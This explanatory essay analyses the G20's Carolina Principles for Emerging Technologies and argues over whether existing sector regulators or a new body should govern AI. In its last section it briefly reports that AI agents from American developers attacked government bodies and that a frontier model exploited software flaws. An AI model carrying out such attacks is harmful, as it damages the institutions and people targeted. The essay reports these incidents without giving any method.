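# The G20's Carolina Principles and Light-Touch AI Governance

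## The G20 meeting in Chapel Hill and what was endorsed

The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies are 24 policy aims that ministers of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, endorsed in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026. The United States proposed them as a model of light-touch governance, in which a government relies on existing law and voluntary measures and writes new rules only where it finds a gap. The principles have no legal force. They made news because the United States, China, Russia and the European Union all accepted them despite disagreeing about much of artificial intelligence (AI) policy.

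### How the G20 works

The G20 has 21 members: 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The African Union gained its permanent seat in 2023, which raised the members' share of the world's population from 65 to 80 percent, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The US International Trade Administration still put that share at two-thirds in *Press Registration for the G20 Innovation Ministerial is Open* (2026), and put the members' share of world GDP at about 85 percent.

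The G20 has no charter or permanent staff and takes no votes. A different member holds the presidency each year, hosts the meetings and largely sets the agenda. The United States has the presidency in 2026, and the United Kingdom follows in 2027. Officials draft texts in working groups, and ministers meet by subject to finish and adopt them. The leaders' personal negotiators, known as sherpas, write the summit declaration. South Africa ran 22 working groups and three task forces during its 2025 presidency. In *America Welcomes a New G20*, US secretary of state Marco Rubio (2025) announced that his government would run four working groups on three themes: removing regulatory burdens, affordable energy, and new technology.

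Consensus means no participating member objects. A single holdout can block a sentence or a whole text, so drafters tend to soften the wording until everyone accepts it. If that fails, the chair can publish a statement in their own name, or the members can publish a text that records who disagreed with which part. Neither outcome is rare. In 2025 the G20's AI task force and its working groups on the digital economy and on research and innovation all ended with a chair's statement, according to the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto. Around the time of the Chapel Hill meeting, G20 finance ministers issued a statement that China accepted only in part. China objected to language on trade imbalances and debt, as MLex reported in *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

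Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said the Chapel Hill meeting was the first sectoral ministerial of the US G20 presidency to end in consensus documents (Шафирко, 2026, *Шадаев назвал успешной встречу G20 по инновациям в США*, in the Russian outlet Vesti). By that standard the agreement was an achievement, although consensus is easier to reach on a text that commits countries to little.

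Endorsing the principles does not legally bind a government. It could endorse them in September and set up a powerful new AI regulator in October without breaking any legal duty. A G20 text is not a treaty, so no parliament ratifies it, no court enforces it, and the forum cannot punish a member that ignores it. Other members could still complain, and opponents at home could quote the text against the government. In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ministers also say they want members to apply the principles flexibly, and they call on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty".

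### From drafting to endorsement

The US Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Michael Kratsios directs, hosted the meeting at the Carolina Inn. Kratsios opened it on 1 September and told the delegates that the G20 Innovation Working Group had finalised the principles over several months. Gökkoyun (2026), in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, reported for Turkey's Anadolu agency that Kratsios said adopting them would not mean harmonising the members' legal systems or standardising their regulators, only recognising that the members had common goals and could share principles. He argued for a common text because governments keep meeting the same policy questions, and so need not treat each new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

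Reporters could watch the opening remarks, the conversations with executives and the closing press conference, but not the negotiations, so it is mostly unknown who asked for which phrase. Shadaev claimed that Russia was responsible for the wording on national sovereignty, a risk-based approach to innovation, and the aim of removing barriers to international technology transfer. But a minister addressing a home audience has an obvious reason to claim such influence, and the American hosts needed little persuading on sovereignty.

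On the first afternoon, Kratsios told reporters that China had signed the principles. Rozen and Whittington reported for Reuters that he gave reporters no copy and that the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond. "Signed" was imprecise, since the published text has no signature lines and the ministers write that they "support" the principles.

The lack of a public text affected the coverage. Just before the meeting, *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation*, in Hürriyet Daily News, cited a Bloomberg report that governments would commit to creating no new regulatory bodies for AI. Kratsios had reposted that report. After the endorsement, Bloomberg reported much the same in *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, which ran in The Star. The published principles contain no such sentence.

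Lutnick and Kratsios announced the result at a joint press conference on 2 September. "That means we had all 20 countries agree ..." Lutnick said of the ministers' statement, according to the Indian news agency IANS. He conceded that politics had complicated the talks. He said governments sometimes stay out of a consensus to make a point, but this time they had kept to the topics under discussion.

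### The four texts

The ministers left Chapel Hill with four documents, which press reports often run together.

| Text | Contents | Who makes the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement | Six "pillars" covering innovation policy, AI in public services, workforce skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains | Ministers |
| Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies | 24 aims in three parts, which follow a technology from research through commercialization to wide use | Ministers |
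| G20 AI Prosperity Objectives | Nine aims on AI education, training and jobs | Ministers |
| AI Prosperity Compact | A one-page pledge to invest in training | Any company, university or research institution that takes it up |

The G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement links the other documents. Its first pillar summarizes the Carolina Principles, and in it the ministers aim to build their "own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" them. "Informed by" is weak even for a G20 text, since a government can be informed by a principle and then decide against it. In the third pillar, on workforce skills, the ministers undertake to advance the Objectives and use the Compact. The other four pillars have no companion document.

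The nine G20 AI Prosperity Objectives (2026) cover areas such as apprenticeships, skills credentials and AI literacy for teachers. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) is the private-sector counterpart. It is a form on which an organisation, rather than a government, fills in its name and pledges to support the Objectives and, "on a voluntary basis", to invest in training and reskilling.

The words "artificial intelligence" appear in the Statement, the Objectives and the Compact, but not in the Carolina Principles, where the ministers write only of "emerging technologies". At the closing press conference, Kratsios's own example of a technology that did need new rules was commercial drones, because existing aviation rules were not designed for large-scale drone delivery. Much of the press called the principles an AI accord, which is fair to what the Americans wanted from them but too narrow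 a description of the text.

### Who took part

China sent at least two senior officials. Its science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, held a bilateral meeting with Kratsios. Yicai reported in *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) that Jiang Chenghua, a vice minister of commerce, spoke in the trade sessions and met the heads of the American, Brazilian, Italian and Russian delegations. The Thai site RYT9, citing the Kyodo agency, reported in *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี* that Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, also attended. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology sovereignty, said in an interview after the meeting that agreement on AI is "not easy" among so many countries.

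Company executives were invited as speakers for both days. On 1 September, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of SpaceX spoke by video. Lutnick told Axios that he wanted his own guests on 2 September "only in person" (*Lutnick's G20 summit flex*, 2026). His programme for that day began with breakfast with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, followed by Tom Brown, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI over lunch, and Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir. The consensus was among governments, and companies appear as signatories only in the Compact.

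### Whether "all 20 countries" agreed

Lutnick's phrase is inaccurate because the G20 consists of 19 countries and two regional unions, not 20 countries. He may only have meant "the G20", and Bloomberg also reported a unanimous agreement. It is harder to establish whether every member attended.

None of the four texts lists the governments behind it. The Statement, the Principles and the Objectives identify their authors only as "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". The British Department for Business and Trade published the Statement two days later as *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) and likewise credited "the G20 ministers who met in North Carolina". According to press and government accounts, at least eight members attended: the United States, China, Japan, Russia, Brazil, Italy, the European Union and Türkiye, whose officials met Lutnick on the first day. Hürriyet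 Daily News also expected ministers from Germany, France, India and South Korea. Yicai reported that guest countries attended too.

South Africa is a founding member, and it was almost certainly absent. After the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, which Donald Trump boycotted, the US president declared on social media that South Africa would take no part in the G20's 2026 meetings. Rubio put the decision in writing on 3 December 2025. He accused South Africa of overriding American objections during its own presidency, and wrote that the United States would not invite its government to participate "during our presidency". That covers the whole year and every kind of meeting, and the record since then fits it:

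- The US had already left South Africa out of a sherpas' meeting a few days before Rubio's announcement. A senior South African official called this a breach of protocol, as EWN reported in *DIRCO considers SA's non-invitation to first G20 sherpas' meeting* (2025).
- In April 2026 South Africa's finance minister said that the US had given his delegation no accreditation for that month's finance talks, according to Bizcommunity, in *G20 rift widens as South Africa excluded from key finance discussions* (2026).
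- In October the US held the foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta without South Africa, and China publicly backed South Africa's continued participation, as told in IANS's *China backs South Africa after US leaves it out of G20 ministerial* (2026).
- The invitation list for the December summit omits South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times, in *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

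The Reuters and Bloomberg reports from Chapel Hill do not mention South Africa, so its absence from that meeting is an inference, though a strong one, from the policy and from the meetings before and after. An exception in September would have been a striking reversal, and the South African ambassador did not hint at one the following month, when he said that his country had moved on and was already talking to the British about 2027 (Daily Maverick, *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub*, 2026).

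South African diplomats dispute that the host may do this. Anil Sooklal, the country's high commissioner in India, argued that no single member can change the forum's composition, as ANI reported in *No one country has right to unilaterally change makeup of G20* (2026). If Sooklal is right, a text that South Africa had no chance to discuss is a consensus only of the members who came, not of the G20. The ministers avoided that argument, intentionally or not, by claiming agreement only among those who assembled. Lutnick could therefore accurately say only that every member present accepted the texts. The accounts above do not mention an African Union delegation either, so it is unclear whether any African member took part.

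### The leaders' summit in December

Trump will host the G20 leaders at his Doral resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. According to Bloomberg, the hosts will present the principles there for formal adoption. Adoption would raise the endorsement from technology and trade ministers to heads of government, which would add political weight but no legal force. South Africa would again have no part in it.

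As of 6 December no draft of the leaders' declaration appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how it treats the principles. The leaders could endorse them by name, attach them as an annex, "take note" of them, or leave them out. *G20 USA* (2026), Global Governance Media's volume of leaders' articles for the meeting, lists technology as one of the summit's three official themes, under the heading "Innovation Through Technology". However, two anonymous delegates quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) described a narrower American agenda for the declaration: immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade", with no mention of technology. They spoke at the turn of July, two months before Chapel Hill, and the draft may have changed a good deal since.

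The leaders may also fail to agree on a declaration. The ministers' endorsement of 2 September would still stand, because nothing in the text makes it conditional on the leaders' approval.

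## What the text of the Carolina Principles asks governments to do

The Carolina Principles are four pages long, with a five-paragraph preamble followed by 24 aims in three parts. Seven aims cover research and development, eight cover testing new products and bringing them to market, and nine cover getting people and organisations to use them. Aim III.6, for example, is the sixth aim in the third part.

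In the preamble, the G20 ministers agree with Kratsios that new technologies raise familiar policy questions, and write that governments should learn from how mature technologies developed under earlier rules. They do not name any of these technologies, and the lesson depends a good deal on which one a government picks. The commercial internet, for example, developed with few special rules, while civil aviation developed under strict licensing. Kratsios said the principles could be applied "to any novel development and within any legal system", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). That is probably true, but mainly because the principles are so general.

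By a rough count, only ten of the 24 aims concern regulation. Most of the press coverage was about regulation, but the one-sentence summary of the principles in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) omits it and covers research, commercialization and adoption. Many of the other aims are routine, such as simpler grant applications (I.4), introductions between researchers and companies (II.8) and digital literacy courses (III.8). A less usual aim, I.7, encourages governments to keep and share the intermediate results of discontinued projects, so that other researchers can learn from work that would otherwise be lost.

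### Paying for new technology

Blended finance (I.2) combines public and private money to fund the same innovation. Early-stage technology is unattractive to private investors because many projects fail and the successful ones take years to return a profit. If a government covers part of the cost, the remaining risk may be small enough for a venture fund to accept. The ministers want to encourage this across "technology readiness levels", a scale, usually of nine steps, that runs from a basic scientific observation to a system in routine use.

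The European Union already runs a scheme of this kind, the EIC Accelerator. A company can receive a grant of up to €2.5 million and an investment of up to €10 million, according to the EIB, the EU's investment bank. In return for the investment, the public investor receives shares or something close to them, such as a convertible loan, according to the European Innovation Council's *What is the EIC Accelerator?*. The Council's *61 start-ups and SMEs secure EIC support in latest round* (2026) reports that officials interviewed 121 applicants, chose 61 and proposed €467 million for them, or about €7.7 million each. About 85 percent of those chosen were to get both a grant and an investment.

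"Blended" in the EU scheme refers to two kinds of public money. Private money should then follow, and CORDIS, the EU's research portal, describes the scheme as a catalyst to "crowd in other investors". Applicants must already have tested their technology in a laboratory and other relevant settings. I.2 also covers basic research, where blending is harder because there is often nothing yet for an investor to own. A government may also subsidise projects that investors would have funded anyway, and the ministers suggest no way to identify these projects.

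Under results-based funding (II.2), a government publishes what a solution must do, promises a prize, milestone payments or a purchase, and pays whoever meets the criteria. An ordinary research grant pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Market Shaping* calls funding for inputs "push" and funding for outputs and outcomes "pull". The Center for Global Development's *Case for More Pull Financing* points out that with pull funding the government does not have to pick the winner in advance.

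One form is the advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?* credits a 2009 commitment for pneumococcal vaccines with helping to speed up access to them. More recently, the United Kingdom has announced commitments in areas including AI hardware and low-carbon concrete. The size of the reward is hard to set because serious companies stay away if it is too small, and the government overpays if it is too large. The government also has to define success beforehand, which is easier for a vaccine than for open-ended research. The ministers limit II.2 to cases where conventional funding gives too little incentive for a particular breakthrough.

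A government can also buy a new product for its own use (II.7). The first customers for a new product often pay the most and take the most risk, so private buyers may prefer to wait. A hospital or transport authority that buys early gives the maker income and evidence from real use. The usual purchasing rules can hinder such purchases because they tend to favour low prices and established suppliers. Relaxing the rules helps newcomers but makes favouritism harder to spot, which is presumably why the G20 ministers ask for procurement that is "transparent, competitive, and innovation-friendly". They use firmer language about AI in the Ministerial Statement, where they write that they "will pursue practical measures to develop and procure AI technology" for public services and that they aim to measure the results of pilot projects before deciding what to expand.

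### Testing under supervision

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* explains that a law or a regulator first creates the scheme, which typically offers limited waivers or protection from enforcement. A company then applies, agrees with the regulator on limits such as the number of users and the length of the trial, runs the test, and reports the results. Afterward, the company may bring the product to market under the ordinary rules or abandon it, and the regulator may decide that the rules need changing.

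The ministers divide this process among three aims. II.1 covers sandboxes and "experimental exemptions" from selected rules. II.3 covers the places and equipment for real-world tests, including data and technical facilities. II.4 covers using test results to revise regulations or write new ones, which matters because a sandbox from which the regulator learns nothing is little more than an exemption. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* reports that turning results into better rules remains difficult even in South Korea, which has considerable experience with such experiments.

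G20 members had already discussed sandboxes by 2024, mainly for financial services, according to a policy brief published that year for T20 Brasil, the forum's think-tank group under the Brazilian presidency. Sandboxes have since become common in AI, and the Datasphere Initiative's *AI Sandboxes and the Private Sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. Some do little to loosen the rules. Spain has used its pilot to turn the requirements of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems into practical steps for companies. In a Singaporean pilot, 16 specialist testers examined AI applications from 17 organisations in nine countries. One chatbot handled questions in English safely but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote to it in Mandarin. The OECD notes that both the AI Act and the American AI Action Plan favour sandboxes, so they were probably among the easier points to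 agree on in Chapel Hill.

Exempting a company from a rule during a trial may expose participants to risks that the rule would have prevented, and it can give the company an advantage over competitors that must still obey the rule. Regulators often lack the staff to supervise a complex AI system, and companies may look for the country with the most permissive scheme. But South Korea found that very strict conditions can deter companies, especially small ones. II.1 partly addresses these problems by calling for a supervised environment and "appropriate risk management". The ministers do not mention consent or compensation for people who take part in a trial.

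Pilot projects often need permits too, and a company may wait longer for the permit than the pilot lasts. Under II.5, governments would streamline these approvals, for instance by accepting one application instead of several or by setting the agency a shorter deadline. The ministers' reason is that supervised environments "carry lower risk and therefore warrant consideration of expedited review". That is reasonable for a delivery robot confined to a few streets, where an operator can stop it and the damage stays local. It is less convincing for a test whose effects could spread beyond the site, such as the release of an engineered organism. Governments would only have to consider a faster review, so they could still decline one for riskier tests.

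### Standards that specify results

III.4 favours "performance-based and outcome-oriented standards". A design standard for cars might require a particular type of brake, while a performance standard would set the distance within which a car must stop from a given speed. Under a performance standard, the manufacturer chooses the brake and can adopt a better one without waiting for a new standard. Performance standards therefore suit technology that changes quickly. They also make it harder for established companies to have their own designs written into the rules.

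Performance standards work only as well as the tests behind them. It is much harder to measure whether an AI system treats job applicants fairly than to measure stopping distance, and a company may tune its product to pass the test without improving it in ordinary use. The ministers seem aware of the problem, since the Statement encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI". Where no good test exists, a rule about process, such as a duty to keep records or to have an outsider check the system, may be easier to enforce than a rule about results.

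### The opportunity-cost clause

In III.6 the ministers aim to "consider the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors" when they evaluate regulatory approaches. Opportunity cost is the value of what someone gives up by choosing one option over another. The reasoning is that regulators tend to give more weight to the harm from letting a dangerous product through than to the harm from delaying a useful one. The victims of a dangerous product are visible and the regulator gets the blame, while the people whom a delayed product would have helped usually never find out. Six days after the meeting, the Council for Innovation Promotion, an American group that campaigns for strong intellectual property rights, wrote to Lutnick and Kratsios that it "particularly" welcomed the attention to the costs of delay (C4IP, 2026). The idea is close to existing practice, since many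 governments already compare costs and benefits before they adopt a major rule.

As an invented example of such a comparison, suppose a new diagnostic tool would save 200 lives in its first year but may have a hidden flaw that would cause 4,000 deaths in that year. A regulator can require a year of testing before release, which is certain to find the flaw if it exists, so that the maker can fix it. During that year, 200 people would die whom the tool would have saved. The expected number of deaths prevented by testing is 4,000 multiplied by the probability of a flaw.

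| Assumed probability of the flaw | Expected deaths that testing prevents | Lives lost by waiting | Net effect of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 200 | 160 more deaths |
| 5% | 200 | 200 | None |
| 10% | 400 | 200 | 200 fewer deaths |

The break-even probability is 200 divided by 4,000, or 5 percent. If expected deaths are all that matters, the regulator should release the tool at once when the chance of a flaw is below 5 percent and wait when it is above. Both sides could accept every other number and still disagree about the decision because one thinks the chance of a flaw is 1 percent and the other thinks it is 10 percent. For a new technology, there may be little evidence to settle that disagreement.

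The break-even point also depends on the other assumptions. If the test would find only half of all flaws, the break-even point rises to 10 percent. If a six-month test worked just as well and resulted in only 100 deaths, the break-even point would fall to 2.5 percent, so a regulator that can test faster can justify testing more often. If the flaw could kill a million people, a probability of 0.02 percent would justify the full-year test. Few people could confidently say whether the risk from a new technology is above or below a number that small.

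The ministers do not say who should estimate the probability, who carries the burden of proof, or what a regulator should do when estimates differ tenfold. III.6 mentions the harm from delay but leaves the harm from accidents to the "other factors", so on its own it leans towards faster release. III.4 is more even, referring to a "balance of risk considerations and opportunities". The ministers also qualify III.6 at the end by recognising that "trustworthy, secure, and timely" adoption can maximise the benefits. An accident that frightened people away from a technology could delay its benefits longer than a test would have.

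### How the wording limits the commitment

Each of the three lists opens with the words "We aim to". University of Toronto researchers who track whether G7 and G20 members keep their promises use the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) to decide what counts as a promise. Statements with "will", "commit" or "pledge" generally count. "Support" and "encourage" count only sometimes, and general aspirations do not count. "Aim to" is not on the manual's lists. A coder might treat it like "seek" or "intend to", which do count, but many of the aims would still be too vague to measure. The researchers also exclude statements in which members "support the principles" of an initiative, which is very close to what the ministers wrote in Chapel Hill.

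Verb choice seems to matter in practice. The manual describes a 2020 analysis by John Kirton and Jessica Rapson of more than 200 G20 commitments, in which the strength of the verb predicted compliance better than any other factor they examined. Strong verbs may not cause governments to act, since governments may save them for things they already plan to do. Either way, a weak verb is a sign that compliance is less likely, and the manual classes "consider", the main verb of the opportunity-cost clause, as low-binding.

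Further qualifications narrow the aims:

| Wording | Where it appears | What it leaves to each government |
|---|---|---|
| "where appropriate" | I.2, II.1, III.1, III.4 | Deciding which cases are suitable |
| "as permitted under applicable legal frameworks" | II.1 | Keeping its existing law |
| "subject to applicable conditions" | II.7 | Setting its own terms for public purchases |
| "among other factors" | III.6 | Deciding how much the cost of delay should count |
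| "applied in a flexible manner" | Preamble | Adapting all 24 aims to its own law and circumstances |
| "preserve national sovereignty" | Preamble | Writing its own policies |

These phrases suit both cautious and permissive governments. A government could cite the same aim whether it opens fifty sandboxes or none, since it can say that none would be appropriate. A regulator could record what would be lost by delaying a product and still ban it. It is hard to think of a policy, short of giving up on innovation altogether, that would clearly contradict the principles as a whole. A few aims are concrete enough for an outsider to check, such as simplifying grant applications, but the ministers set no baseline for measuring progress.

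### What is missing, and which safeguards remain

The principles never name AI, so they contain nothing specific to it, such as provisions on testing models for dangerous capabilities or reporting AI accidents. Early news coverage is not fully reliable on this point. Before the text was public, Rozen and Whittington reported, based on Kratsios's speech, that the countries had agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI. The published text contains no such commitment and only states an aim to focus new rules on matters that existing law cannot adequately address.

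The ministers also set no duties for the companies that develop a technology. They set no risk thresholds, meaning levels of capability or potential harm above which stricter rules would apply. They set no deadlines or spending targets, require no progress reports, and give no institution the job of following up. The principles therefore lack targets, timetables and self-monitoring, which the Toronto manual lists among its "compliance catalysts", features of a commitment that guide governments in carrying it out.

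The principles leave duties and thresholds to national law, which is partly defensible because the document is about how governments should make policy. But the ministers go into some detail about how to speed a product up and hardly any about how to stop one. None of the 24 aims is about withdrawing a dangerous product or investigating an accident. The nearest is III.5, on updating rules that no longer fit the technology in use, which could mean tightening or relaxing them.

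The word "safety" does not appear either. The ministers use "secure" and "trustworthy" instead, which do not mean quite the same thing. Security usually means protection against attack or theft, and a system that is well protected against hackers can still injure its users. "Trustworthy" could include safety, but the ministers do not define it. The Statement uses somewhat more protective language. It refers to "human-centric" innovation, "risk-based approaches" and "protecting our peoples from risks", none of which appears in the principles. It is unclear whether anyone tried to include them.

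Most of the safeguards in the principles are conditions on particular aims. The principles pair exemptions from rules, where safeguards matter most, with supervision and risk management. Governments that share results from discontinued projects should respect the law on privacy, security, data protection and intellectual property. Simpler research grants should still be transparent and accountable. The only general safeguard is the preamble's statement that the principles "respect and uphold members' commitments to fundamental freedoms". Those commitments differ widely among members, and the statement does not add to them.

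## Existing regulators or a new AI agency

The Carolina Principles contain no agreement against setting up new AI regulators, although the Americans had wanted one and several news reports said there was one. The Trump administration was itself still debating a new AI body during the meeting, as Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*.

### Three accounts of new agencies

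Reuters, in a report by Rozen, and Bloomberg, in the article that ran in The Star, gave accounts that differ from the ministers' own text:

| Who | When | On new AI agencies |
|---|---|---|
| A White House official, to Reuters | Before the talks | The United States would press members not to set up new organisations to regulate AI development |
| Bloomberg | After the endorsement | The document calls on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI |
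| The G20 ministers, in the published principles | 2 September | Nothing. Governments should apply existing sector frameworks "where appropriate" and focus new rules on gaps |

The official was describing an American goal, so the statement can be true even though the document does not include that goal. Bloomberg's sentence describes the document itself, which does not support it. A reader could infer Bloomberg's claim because a government that relies on its existing regulators has less need of a new one, but the ministers also allow for new rules where existing law falls short and do not specify who would enforce them.

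The stronger reading persisted after the text was published. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) appeared two days after the endorsement. MeriTalk stayed closer to the wording and kept "where appropriate", but its opening sentence still described members as relying on existing rules "rather than creating new requirements".

Nobody has published a draft, so it is unknown whether a clause on agencies ever existed. Bloomberg's reporters may have seen an early version or relied on officials who described the principles as they wished them to be. Kratsios told delegates on the opening day that the working group had already finalised the text, which makes a last-minute deletion less likely. The Americans may have meant to argue against a new regulator in speeches and private meetings rather than in the text. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump on AI, told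 ministers by video that he opposed a new AI regulator because "a thicket of laws" already applied.

Kratsios's summary was also stricter than the text. According to his prepared remarks, countries would agree to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Urges Hands-off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026), a version of the Reuters story, reports that he used the phrase at the meeting. Insurance Journal's version, *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026), puts only the word "novel" in quotation marks, so he may have departed from his script.

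In the final wording of III.2, the G20 ministers aim to "focus any new regulation on novel considerations" that existing law "cannot adequately address". "Focus" is looser than "reserve" because it still lets a government write some regulation for matters that aren't novel. The rest of III.2 partly limits that freedom, since new rules should fill gaps "rather than duplicating existing protections". "Reserve" may never have been in a draft and could be a speechwriter's paraphrase, so "focus" is not necessarily a concession that other members won from the Americans.

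The word "adequately" probably matters more, because it lets a government legislate where a law exists but works badly. In the Ministerial Statement, the G20 ministers summarise the same aim but omit that word, referring to matters that existing frameworks "cannot address". Read literally, this would allow new rules only where existing law fails altogether. The ministers adopted both texts on the same day, so the difference is more likely loose summarising than a different policy, but a government that dislikes new rules can quote the Statement's narrower wording.

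### What aims III.1 to III.3 ask for

Under sector-specific regulation, the authority for each field, such as medicines or banking, sets and enforces that field's rules, whatever technology a company uses. Under horizontal regulation, one law covers a technology across all fields, as the EU's AI Act does. In III.1, the ministers favour the sector-specific approach because they say sector regulators have "domain expertise, enforcement tools, and contextual understanding of risks". They refer to governing the use of a technology, but do not mention how companies develop it.

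III.2 covers whatever sector law leaves out. Under III.3, which deals with doubtful cases, governments should rely on existing law where possible. Where it does not fit neatly, they should let regulators choose the "appropriate pathway", presumably meaning the steps a company must take before it can lawfully sell or use a product. The pathway should then stay stable and predictable. Companies value stability, but it is hard to promise for a technology that changes every few months.

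All three aims are about rules, and none settles who enforces them. A parliament can assign a new AI law to an existing ministry, or create a new agency to apply existing laws. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, argued that the US was targeting institutions, because it opposed bodies "that could write rules at all" rather than proposing rules it preferred. If that is right, the US failed to get the part it cared about most into the text.

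### The case for existing regulators

The same language model can draft a hospital's newsletter, sort job applications or advise on a drug dose, and the risk depends almost entirely on the task. A regulator that knows the field can tell which mistakes matter. The British minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer in January, writing that the government prefers to regulate nearly all AI systems "at the point of use" because AI is a general-purpose technology.

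Existing regulators can also act immediately. They already have inspectors, legal powers and working relationships with the companies they oversee, whereas a new agency needs a law, a budget and staff before it can open its first case. A second regulator could also give companies contradictory instructions. For example, a medicines authority might tell a company to keep detailed patient records for tracing errors, while an AI agency tells it to delete them. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister who opposed a single AI regulator, told the House of Lords in June that existing regulators should adopt a set of AI principles and balance them against their duties on growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

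Supporters of a dedicated body can reply that many products now run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model may affect a bank's fraud checker, a hospital's record system and an airline's booking agent. Regulators can each order changes to the products they oversee, but they may all lack the power to make the developer fix the model, or even to see the developer's test results. Each regulator would also need its own AI specialists, and TechRepublic criticised the principles for shifting the burden onto agencies "ill-equipped for autonomous systems".

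### The case for a dedicated body

The case for a new body is strongest for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. They have so many uses that no sector regulator is the obvious one to examine them. Some of the risk also arises before anyone outside the company uses the model, when a bank or medicines regulator has no reason to be involved. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes an exchange in which the British prime minister read out a letter from the country's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its researchers warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

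Few people can test such models. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that AISI has "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". If the government divided a hundred experts equally among 20 regulators, each would have five, probably too few to examine one frontier model thoroughly. Narayan also recalled that early British laws on child labour in factories achieved little because nobody could enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors. Narayan said that protecting people takes institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. This is a good argument for an AI inspectorate, though his government has not proposed one.

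There are also few companies to oversee. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, pointed to Labour's 2024 election promise of binding rules for "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. An agency that oversaw only these companies could be small, and it would not regulate most businesses that use AI.

Defenders of existing regulators can answer that companies could easily capture a small agency that oversees only a handful of them. The agency would depend on them for information, and its staff might hope to work for them later. Asharq Al-Awsat notes that the biggest AI companies want either less regulation or a hand in shaping the rules. Governments can also pool their experts without creating a new regulator, by having one institute advise all the existing ones. Britain does this with AISI, whose main weakness is that companies can refuse to cooperate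 with it.

The disagreement is largely about where the danger arises. If it comes mostly from how people use AI, existing sector regulators are well placed to address it, but if a model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it, they would act too late. Both can be true of different systems, and III.1 to III.3 do not rule out giving a narrow agency responsibility for frontier developers while sector regulators handle everything else.

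### Example: a tool that recommends drug doses

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI tool that uses a patient's weight, kidney function and current medicines to recommend a dose. Many countries would treat this software as a medical device, because the maker intends it to guide the treatment of individual patients. Under III.1, the device regulator would apply its existing rules. The maker would need evidence that the recommendations are sound and would have to report serious errors. The regulator could order a dangerous tool off the market.

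The medical regulator's staff would also know which dosing errors matter. A dose 20 percent too high is seldom dangerous with a common antibiotic such as amoxicillin, but it can be with digoxin, a heart drug whose effective and toxic doses are close together. An AI agency would have to get that knowledge from the medical regulator, so a second authority would add little here.

Updates are harder to fit into the existing rules. A hospital might install a version in June that gives different answers from the version the regulator examined in March. Under III.2, the regulator would write a rule for that problem and leave the rest of device law alone. The US Food and Drug Administration already does something similar by letting makers of AI devices submit a plan for future changes and then carry out those changes without a new application each time. Under III.3, makers should be able to count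 on such a procedure once it exists.

The limits of device law are a bigger problem. Whether software counts as a medical device usually depends on its maker's intended use. A doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot the same question may therefore get an answer that no device regulator has checked. The hospital can forbid this, and the doctor remains professionally responsible for the prescription, but the medical regulator has much less power over the company that built the chatbot.

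### Example: a frontier model that can hack

Anthropic has already trained a general-purpose model, Mythos, that is very good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Ritchie, Mythos uncovered thousands of new security vulnerabilities, and the British finance minister then told banks to prepare for a major security event. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) mentions reports that AI agents from American developers had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

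Under III.1, each sector regulator would protect its own sector. Financial regulators in several countries have warned firms about what frontier AI means for the security of their systems, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. A bank supervisor can require banks to repair flaws faster and test their defences, and an energy regulator can require the same of power companies. The police can prosecute a person who uses the model to break into a network. These measures deal with the targets or the attackers, and none lets an authority examine the model before release or make the developer hold it back.

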